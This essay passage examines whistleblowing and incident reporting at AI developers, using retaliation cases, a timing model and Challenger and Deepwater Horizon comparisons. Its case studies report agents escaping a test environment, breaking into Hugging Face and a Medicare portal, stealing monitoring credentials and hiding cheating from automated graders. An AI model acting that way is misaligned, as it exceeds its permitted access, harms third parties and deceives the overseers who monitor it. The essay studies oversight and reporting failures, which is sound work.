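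Many AI workers in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. Ganz and Koch warn that dismissal could force these workers to leave the country before they can pursue a claim. A dismissed worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The fraud whistleblowers took over a year on average to find work. Ganz and Koch propose letting workers stay temporarily if they have reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported took place.

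There are also only a few frontier developers, and their staff know one another. A researcher with a reputation for going to the authorities may struggle to get hired by a competitor, even if nobody says why. But companies compete hard for people with her skills, and non-profits, universities and governments want them too. So she might find work more quickly than the fraud whistleblowers did, but probably for less money and without access to the most advanced models.

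### Daniel Kokotajlo's exit agreement

An exit agreement is a contract that a company asks departing staff to sign, often with extra pay in return for a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's agreement went further by putting at risk equity that employees had already earned.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems became more capable. The exit agreement would have barred him from ever criticising the company or mentioning the agreement itself. By refusing to sign, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity, which was most of what his family owned.

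The news site Vox reported the terms in May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in the papers, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading the clause, but departing employees could not know whether the company would use it.

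OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the promise not to criticise the company from its standard papers and released former staff from existing promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the equity he had been ready to give up. But the changes did not protect equity that had not yet vested.

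### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team working on how to control future AI systems. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo the year before arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some senior managers, and, after a serious security incident, with members of the board. He said that human resources gave him a formal warning for this, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming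 document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details.

OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. Nobody has published the memo, the warning or the document he shared, so outsiders cannot check either account. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for using its highest internal channel. If OpenAI's is right, he broke a confidentiality rule, and his earlier warning did not exempt him from it.

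Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 also dispute the company's reasons for firing them.

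An employer can have two motives at once, or can find a real breach of the rules only because it went looking for one. For some kinds of report, California now presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of the report was retaliation unless the employer can justify it. Ganz and Koch want AI whistleblower laws to include the same presumption. Such a presumption would help the researcher most if she kept a dated copy of her warning without breaking the company's rules on confidential files.

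### When the warning was part of the job

The researcher's employer might also argue that giving the warning was part of her job and so does not count as whistleblowing. Some courts have accepted a version of this argument. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The case concerned a prosecutor who had written a memo questioning a search warrant.

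Private companies are subject to statutes rather than the First Amendment, and the statutes vary. California's general whistleblower law protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", but it covers only suspected breaches of law. SB 53 covers dangers, but does not include the wording about job duties. A court would still have good reason to protect reports made as part of the job, because SB 53 applies only to employees responsible for critical safety risks, and excluding those reports would leave hardly any of their internal warnings protected.

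If every critical test result were a protected disclosure, a company could still dismiss a safety researcher for bad work, but it might have to prove that this was the reason. The employer's objection is that a company must be able to judge the quality of its researchers' work, and this protection might make it hard to dismiss one whose results were careless.

Retaliation is also harder to prove when reporting problems is part of the employee's job. An accountant who reports one fraud can point to the date when her manager's attitude changed. A safety researcher who criticises twenty tests a year would have to show which criticism led to her dismissal. She can make this easier by sending a separate message that describes the danger and says she is reporting it under the company's policy on raising concerns.

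### How long reinstatement and back pay take

A worker who wins a retaliation case may get her job and lost pay back, but the case can take years. Robert MacLean, an air marshal who warned the press about plans to put marshals on fewer flights, lost his job in 2006 and returned to work only in 2015.

UBS fired Trevor Murray, a bond analyst, in 2012 after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research. UBS said it was cutting staff. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2022, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2024. In February 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court set the verdict aside again on other grounds and ordered a new trial. Murray had to live without the money while he waited. Most cases end sooner, often in a settlement.

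A reinstatement order helps a whistleblower less in AI than in most fields. After three years, the researcher's model would be obsolete, her team might no longer exist, and her knowledge of the company's systems would be out of date. Ganz and Koch therefore want courts to be able to order temporary relief early in a case, if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law, and to keep it in force during any appeal. This could keep her employed, or at least paid, while the court decided.

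### What an outside report can cost the developer

Developers fear the loss of trade secrets most. How much a report reveals depends on the danger. The researcher only has to say that the team tested the wrong version of the model, which would be of little use to a competitor. An employee who thinks that a new architecture makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor may have to describe the architecture, which could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. A newspaper would make that description public, whereas an authority can keep it confidential, although every additional copy could be stolen.

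Disclosure can also expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The convention in software security is to give the maker time to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. A weakness in a model's safeguards may take longer to repair, because the developer might have to retrain the model. Until then, a public warning helps attackers as well as potential victims. The worker can limit the harm by telling the public what the flaw could cause and explaining how to exploit it only to people who can fix it.

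A mistaken alarm can delay a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a two-week delay would postpone about $190 million in revenue, and some customers might switch to a competitor in the meantime. If the danger would cause $10 billion of harm and the delay would prevent it, waiting is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 1.9% chance of being right. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, it would lose money by waiting unless the chance was above 19%. Between those probabilities, the public would want a delay that the company has a financial reason to refuse.

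The fraud cases give some idea of how often outside reports fail. Dey and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of suits ended in a settlement, and that government investigations averaged 409 days. A suit that ended without a settlement was not necessarily mistaken, since a true claim can fail for lack of evidence. About 30% of suits ended in a settlement when the employee had gone straight outside, compared with 25% when the employee had first told the company. Employees who skipped the internal channel therefore did not appear to have weaker cases, although companies may have resolved many of the strongest internal reports before anyone sued.

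Outside reports may make discussion inside the company less candid. If employees expect to read their doubts in a newspaper or a lawsuit, they may stop writing them down, and executives may restrict meetings to people they trust. Safety researchers would then see less of what they are supposed to check. This effect is plausible, but no one has measured it at an AI developer. Employees can also become less candid when a company punishes someone for speaking up.

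### What suppressing a report can cost

A company that ignores a worker's concern can push the worker to report it outside. *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (Davis Polk, 2012) describes a 2011 survey in which one in six employees who reported misconduct had ever gone outside, and 84% of those had tried the company first. *The State of Speak Up Cultures Today* (Ethics Resource Center, 2014) reports that in a 2013 survey, half of those who went outside said the problem was continuing and they thought an outsider could stop it. *Whistleblower Protection* (Harned, 2014) adds that in the same survey, 40% feared losing their job without outside help, 29% said the company had not acted, and only 14% mentioned the prospect of a large reward. A company that retaliates to protect its secrets may therefore make a leak more likely.

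Suppressing reports also loses useful information. In Brown's survey, managers and compliance staff said that 56% of the reports they knew about led the organisation to find wrongdoing and at least partly deal with it. In the hotline studies, companies that made more use of internal reports faced fewer lawsuits. NAVEX Global cites research linking external reports to more lawsuits and worse performance later, though neither link proves cause and effect.

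Regulators can punish companies for suppressing reports. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that discouraged staff from reporting to the SEC. A frontier developer could easily afford that fine, since a company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in $10 million in about 18 hours. Ganz and Koch argue that fines should be a proportion of revenue, because AI companies often take in more than $5 billion a year and can treat a fixed payment as a cost of doing business.

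The danger itself can cost the developer far more. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that grounding the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, many times what extra pilot training or an earlier redesign would probably have cost. The case shows how much a company can lose when information about a danger does not reach the people who could act on it, although Boeing did not simply bury one clear warning. If a developer suppressed a report and a catastrophe followed, it might also lose its customers' trust, and both it and its competitors might face much stricter laws.

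### Costs by route

In the table, "data" means someone has measured the cost, always in industries other than AI. "Argument" means the claim is based on reasoning or individual cases.

| Route | Cost to the whistleblower | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Bad treatment for 34% to 42% of people who report, most of them probably internally (data); warnings may not count as protected reports (argument) | Staff time and perhaps a short delay (argument) |
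| Authority | Possibly fewer dismissals but more informal reprisals (data, small numbers); income 7.3% to 8.6% lower after a fraud suit (data, indirect measure) | Investigations averaging 409 days in fraud suits (data); some risk to secrets, or a long delay over a mistaken alarm (argument) |
| Independent evaluator or adviser | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the contact breaks confidentiality rules (argument) | Secrets reach more people, though a contract may bind them (argument) |
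| Public | Dismissal, a lawsuit over secrets and little legal protection in the United States (argument) | Rivals learn secrets and attackers learn of unfixed flaws (argument) |
| Any route, if the company suppresses the report | Retaliation that grows with each attempt (data, from people seeking advice) | More reports to outsiders (data, from surveys); more lawsuits (data, cause unproven); a preventable disaster (argument) |

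## How long each route takes and how much time there is

With ten days until the launch, the researcher also has to think about how fast each recipient can act. The time between a danger arising and someone removing it has five parts:

1. Noticing: someone realises that something is wrong.
2. Deciding to report: that person gets past doubt, fear of retaliation and the hope that a colleague will speak first.
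3. Reaching someone with power: the report passes through a manager, a hotline or an inbox to a person who can order a change.
4. Verifying: that person, or an expert they trust, checks whether the claim is true and how much it matters.
5. Acting: someone delays the launch, stops the test or closes the security hole.

The response time covers only the last three steps, but the first two also use up available time. If the researcher waits eight days before reporting, as employees who use company hotlines typically do, everyone else has two days left.

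Each route has delays at different steps. In a company, delays come mostly from managers who don't pass a claim on and executives who don't act on it. At an authority, most of the delay comes from verifying the claim. A journalist also has to verify it, and after publication the company or the government still has to decide what to do.

### A simple model of the choice

A short formula can show the trade-off between a fast recipient and a willing one. It is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI companies, and every value below is an assumption. The chance that a route averts the harm is

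p × (1 − e^(−D/m))

where D is the time available in days, counted from the report, m is the recipient's mean response time, and p is the chance that the recipient acts at all, however late. The part in brackets is the chance that a recipient who is going to act does so in time. It is 63% when the time available equals the mean response time and 95% when it is three times as long.

Suppose the company has p = 0.5 and m = 5 days, and an authority has p = 0.7 and m = 60 days. The authority is more likely to act because it has no launch to protect, but it is slower because it has to get the facts from outside. Sixty days is not unusually slow. The median company takes 28 days to close a hotline case, the EU's Whistleblower Directive gives authorities three months to provide feedback, and the US nuclear regulator closes most allegations within 150 days. In all three cases, the danger may end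 well before the formal process does.

With ten days left, the chance of averting the harm is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−10/5)), or about 0.43, through the company and 0.7 × (1 − e^(−10/60)), or about 0.11, through the authority. If she reports to both at once, the harm happens only if both fail, so the chance of averting it is 1 − (0.57 × 0.89), or about 0.49. If she reports to the company immediately but waits a week to write to the authority, the authority has three days left to act, and the combined chance is 0.45.

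In the last two columns of the table, the company's p is 0.05 instead, because her report goes to a hostile manager who will almost certainly bury it.

| Route | 10 days | 180 days | 10 days, hostile manager | 180 days, hostile manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Authority only | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Both at once | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Company first, authority after a week | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

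With the original values, the company is the better single route for about the first 75 days. By then the company's chance of success has nearly reached its ceiling of 0.5, while the authority's is still rising. Waiting a week before going outside lowers the chance of success by four percentage points when she has ten days and by almost nothing when she has six months.

With the hostile manager, the authority becomes the better route however little time is left, and waiting a week lowers her chance from 0.15 to 0.08. She doesn't need a precise estimate of her manager's attitude, because with ten days left the company route is better than the authority as long as the company's p is above about 0.12. She would also gain far more by finding a better recipient inside the company than by writing to the authority. If a safety lead would act with a probability of 0.5, going around her manager raises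 her chance from 0.04 to 0.43.

The figures for two reports assume that the routes succeed or fail independently, which is probably wrong. An authority may ask the company and accept its answer, so that it fails whenever the company would have failed. The chance of success with ten days left is then no better than the company's own 0.43. If the two routes tend to succeed in different circumstances, the chance could be as high as 0.54. An official's phone call could also raise the company's p by making a hesitant executive act, or lower it by making the company's lawyers defensive.

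The formula also assumes that a willing recipient is equally likely to act on any day. An authority whose staff sort new reports once a week has almost no chance of acting on the first day, but an official who sees a launch date at the top of the letter may respond much faster than average. It also assumes that the warning is right, and it leaves out the downsides of each route for the researcher.

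### The Hugging Face attack

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show which steps take up the time in practice. The first is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through Artifactory, a tool OpenAI had provided for fetching software packages. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time an internal team sees agents posting on an improvised message board and going online without permission. |
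| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation and to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume on a rebuilt system. |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
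| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI, which begins to stop the evaluation within six hours. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |

OpenAI's internal team noticed the behaviour about 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, and its on-call staff noticed it two weeks before. The delay came after they noticed it. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of its existence and significance on 5 and 6 July. Someone who could have stopped the run had the information but judged that stopping it was unnecessary, and the information had not reached the people who might have judged differently.

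Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The qualification is reasonable because agents often try odd things in tests of this kind, and most of those attempts come to nothing. The evidence about May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

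While the attack was under way between 11 and 13 July, no OpenAI employee is known to have realised what the agents were doing, so no one could have reported it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI took another six days to notice that anything was wrong, then started shutting the evaluation down in less than six hours.

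### Whether a report could have stopped it

An employee who disagreed with the decision of 27 June had 14 days to get someone to overrule it. With the values assumed above, an internal report would have had a 0.47 chance of success and a report to an authority 0.15. For a member of the team that saw the behaviour in late May, the chances would have been 0.50 for an internal report and 0.37 for a report to an authority. The figures for the authority are too high, because no American authority had a clear power to stop an internal test. An internal report therefore had the best chance of success, and because there was plenty of time, the outcome depended on whether the company would act.

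The two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier had already tried that route, by email, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. They said the company added no security protocols in response. Two employees also told the newspaper that executives had brushed aside other questions about testing or acted on them too slowly. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

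If the employees' account is right, their warning quickly reached people with power, who did not act on it, so a faster hotline would have made no difference. Better monitoring probably would have helped, because OpenAI estimates that the system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate supports the employees' complaint, although OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done.

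An outside report might have helped most after the attack. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. An OpenAI employee who knew about the message board and had read Hugging Face's disclosure could have told either company or the police that the two might be connected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

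Even a connection made that late would have been useful, because on 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Authorities took longer to respond. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of 24 August, about five weeks after the company publicly admitted its part in the attack.

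### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read internal files and created a test file on the server, using a flaw that other intruders could also have found. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. The table divides the response into five steps.

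| Step | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs | Up to 55 days |
| Deciding to report | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Reaching someone who could respond | Agency staff found the email in a daily check of a public inbox | Almost 36 hours |
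| Verifying | Agency staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September | 4 days |
| Acting | The agency took the portal offline | The same day |

For the first 55 days, no reporting channel could have helped because, as far as anyone has shown, nobody knew. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew which agency was affected and could have sent the same email in August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). His words suggest that OpenAI had waited for complete information. The company also apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

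An employee who saw the internal record in August could have asked why nobody had told the Australians. The company could easily have told them, since this required only an email and would not have delayed any product. An employee who reported directly to Services Australia would have had little protection, because SB 53 does not cover reports to that agency. An intrusion into a statistics website is also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so the employee would have had to argue that an agent breaking into government systems unnoticed was a sign of something much worse.

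An authority can lose time even when the company responsible sends it a detailed report, as the government did here. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. An anonymous worker's tip to the same address would probably have waited longer, because the agency could not have called anyone for technical details.

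Koch and his co-authors treat both cases as evidence that OpenAI discloses incidents only when it has to. They note that it disclosed the Hugging Face attack after Hugging Face did and kept quiet for weeks about another incident, on a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found it. The Medicare case fits their argument, but the Hugging Face case fits it less well because OpenAI informed the victim on the day it made the connection and the public one day later.

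### Deadlines for developers' own reports

A legal deadline could shorten the 29 days. Three sets of rules require developers to report certain incidents within a fixed time.

| Rules | Time limit | When the clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an authority such as the police |
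| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | A new state office |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns of its model's involvement | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

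The EU's signatories have the most finely divided deadlines, which vary by type of harm and are shortest for the harm that can spread fastest. New York sets a single limit of three days, which is enough time to say what happened but often not why. California allows the most time in ordinary cases and the least, 24 hours, in an emergency. As published by Counsel Stack, the 24-hour rule applies only to an incident that has already occurred and now threatens someone's life.

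All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them shortens the time it takes to discover one. An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself, but the enacted text counts from discovery. In the Medicare case, a deadline counted from the breach would have passed on 3 July, weeks before OpenAI is known to have found the breach. Counting from discovery is fair, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, but it also means that a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report. Requiring developers to search past agent runs at regular intervals would address this.

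If the time limits had run from 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, it would have had to report the breach by 15 August under New York's limit, by 17 August under the EU's limit for cybersecurity breaches, and by 27 August under California's. OpenAI sent its email at least two weeks after each of these dates. But those reports would have gone to New York, EU or California officials, who would then have had to decide whether to alert the Australian government. A duty to tell the victim directly would have worked better. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

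In the Hugging Face case, a 15-day deadline counted from the 27 June alert would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack. New York's deadline would have fallen on 30 June, early enough for an official to ask why the evaluation was still running. However, the on-call staff did not think they were seeing a reportable incident, and a deadline would not have changed their minds.

SB 53's deadline probably applied to neither case. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody stole model weights. The only remaining trigger is a model deceiving its developer, and OpenAI found that agents had tried to hide their cheating from automated graders but saw little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. Outsiders cannot check whether the company filed a report anyway, because California exempts the reports' contents from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The first official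 summary is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

On 16 September, OpenAI set its own timetable for telling the public about incidents. It intends to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Incidents that affect other organisations go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice as soon as possible. Although outsiders have most at stake in these cases, a slower public notice makes sense as long as the affected organisation is told at once, because publishing a flaw in its website before it has fixed it would help attackers.

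An early report can be valuable even when it is incomplete. Hugging Face published its disclosure without knowing who had attacked it. That disclosure led OpenAI to make contact, and three days later the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were investigating the same attack.

### What an emergency lane would need

None of these deadlines applies to a worker's warning, and SB 53 sets no time limit for the attorney general to read one. An emergency lane would be a separate route, with its own staff and time limits, for reports of harm that may be only hours or days away.

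The model suggests that such a lane should improve speed first, because for urgent dangers an authority would gain much more from acting faster than from being more willing to act. With ten days left, the authority's chance of averting the harm is 0.11. If it were certain to act but still took 60 days on average, the chance would rise only to 0.15. If it stayed at p = 0.7 and cut its mean response time to ten days, the chance would be 0.44, about the same as the company's. At five days, it would be 0.61.

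The lane would need a narrow test for entry, or ordinary complaints would soon fill it. The form could ask by what date the harm might become irreversible and what action would prevent it. Staff would then sort reports by severity and the time available. The researcher could answer that the launch is in ten days and that rerunning one test would settle the matter. A general complaint about the pace of AI development would fail the second question and belong on another route.

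Someone also has to be available to respond at any hour. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a weekend, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Checking an inbox once a day is too slow, and an inbox open to everyone attracts hoaxes. An authority could give developers, evaluators and workers' lawyers a telephone number for a duty officer, who could ask a few questions that a hoaxer would struggle to answer. Access to the number should not depend on personal connections. According to DT Next, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a serious flaw to OpenAI through its official programme, but the report made no progress until one of them contacted friends at the company and its head of security directly.

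The duty officer would need an expert to call, and the expert would need enough information to find the facts. For a report about a test, the model version, the time of the run and the location of the log could be enough. The authority could agree in advance with each developer on a named executive who must answer the expert's questions within hours. It would also need a list of who else to inform. In Australia, drawing up that list during the incident contributed to a nine-day delay in informing the AI Safety Institute.

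The hardest part to design is the default when nobody can verify a claim in time. OpenAI has adopted a rule for its automated monitors that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Under the same rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to show that the agents' behaviour was harmless, rather than decide whether it was bad enough to justify a halt.

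OpenAI also plans a protocol for escalating misbehaviour that employees spot, and could apply the same default to those reports. The right time limit depends on how expensive a pause is. Pausing an internal evaluation wastes some computing time, so a half-hour limit is reasonable. Delaying a launch costs much more. If a new model earns $5 billion a year, as assumed earlier, a two-day delay postpones about $27 million in revenue. If only one emergency report in 20 were right, the company would postpone about $550 million in revenue for each justified delay. That is worthwhile if the danger is a weapon or a large cyberattack, but not if it is an embarrassing chatbot. For the researcher's report, a sensible default might be to hold the launch unless someone shows within two days that her team tested the right version.

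American authorities could not impose this default today, but their duty officer could call the executive, ask which version the team had tested, and record the time of the question. An executive who then launched without an answer could not later claim that nobody had raised the issue. This safeguard would be weak, but an authority could set it up without a new law.

Companies and authorities should test their urgent reporting channels with unannounced drills and publish how long each step took, since a channel with sound written procedures may still fail on a Sunday night. Some dangers will develop too quickly for even a good channel. If thieves need one hour to copy a model's weights, a recipient who always acts but takes three hours on average has a 28% chance of stopping them.

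## Stopping work when there is no time to report

Suppose the researcher discovers the faulty test ten hours before the launch instead of ten days. No authority could find out overnight how much the mistake matters, and the board probably couldn't either. The launch will go ahead unless someone with power over it agrees to delay it without knowing the answer. Some industries give ordinary workers stop-work authority, a recognised power to halt an operation before anyone has investigated the concern.

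### The night before the Challenger launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and cold made the rings stiffer and slower to seal. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs what happened next, largely from testimony.

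At 8:45 pm the engineers and their managers joined a conference call with NASA officials. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, more hot gas had got past the seals than on any other. But gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted that he could not quantify the danger.

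George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the advice of the contractor, Thiokol. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that a 53-degree limit might delay the launch until April. Earlier that evening, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with sketches and photographs until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. A senior manager then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend launching. When the call resumed, they told NASA that the data were inconclusive. A NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

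Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of the boosters had failed.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that they were not. He could not, because earlier shuttles with damaged seals had landed safely. When only hours remain, the side that has to prove its case will probably lose, because it has no time to gather proof.

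### Whether an outside report could have worked

The people in charge of the launch never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, rejected his deputy's advice to tell Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at around 11:30 pm but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the matter resolved at his level. Jesse Moore, the head of NASA's space flight office, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, did not know of Thiokol's objections either.

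The commission concluded that these officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It criticised managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, where Mulloy and Reinartz worked, for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of passing them on. It also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

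A member of Congress or a journalist who got a call at midnight would have had less than twelve hours to understand the seals and no power to stop the countdown. But NASA was also an outside recipient for Thiokol's engineers, and a call to Thomas or Aldrich might well have stopped the launch. Either man could have asked Thiokol whether its engineers opposed the launch, which would have taken a few minutes and would not have required him to judge the engineering. NASA had also asked members of the launch team that afternoon to call if any problems arose.

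Thomas testified after the accident, when it was easy to be sure, that with this information "we wouldn't have launched if it hadn't been 53 degrees". Aldrich did hear one warning that morning, when Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him it could not assure that a launch was safe with so much ice on the pad. He understood this as a small extra risk and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's wording ambiguous, so an engineer who called would have needed to say plainly that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

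An outside report would have had a better chance months earlier. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault to the joint's original design and found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, after a seal failed on another joint, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Reporting those waivers that summer would have given investigators about six months before the accident.

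### Stop-work authority on oil rigs

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died and the well leaked for 87 days. BP, which operated the well, and its contractors Transocean and Halliburton all had stop-work programmes. The *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by BOEMRE, then the federal offshore regulator, lists the crew's failure to stop work after multiple warnings as a contributing cause.

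EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that the same investigation found no evidence that crew members knew about all the anomalies of the final two days. The crew had also misread a pressure test and believed the cement had sealed the well. Stop-work authority is little use to people who do not know anything is wrong. The engineers who will release the researcher's model are in the same position, because their file contains a reassuring score.

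Federal rules now require every offshore operator to have a stop-work programme. Under *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, all personnel must have "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal", to stop work that creates an imminent danger. An imminent danger is anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Under a later part of the Code, the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides when work can resume and must put the decision in writing.

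The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), from the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, argues that these rules have serious weaknesses. If workers are responsible for stopping dangerous work, managers can blame them afterwards for not stopping it, even if the workers did not understand the hazard. Safety representatives in Britain have no legal duty to act, while those in Norway can stop the work themselves and are not liable for the cost.

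The Board also objects to making imminent danger the only trigger. Offshore safety depends on several barriers, so that if one fails, another prevents an accident. The loss of a critical barrier should therefore be enough to stop work, even if no accident is near. This standard would fit the researcher's case much better, because one of the company's barriers, a valid test, is missing.

### What discourages workers from stopping work

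Figures on how often workers use stop-work authority are scarce, but investigators have often asked why workers did not use it. Contractors on a Black Elk Energy platform, where an explosion killed three people in 2012, told investigators they had feared losing their jobs. Workers at the Tosco refinery in California, where a fire killed four people in 1999, described pressure to keep production going. These accounts come from sites where accidents happened, so they leave out cases where someone stopped work and no accident followed.

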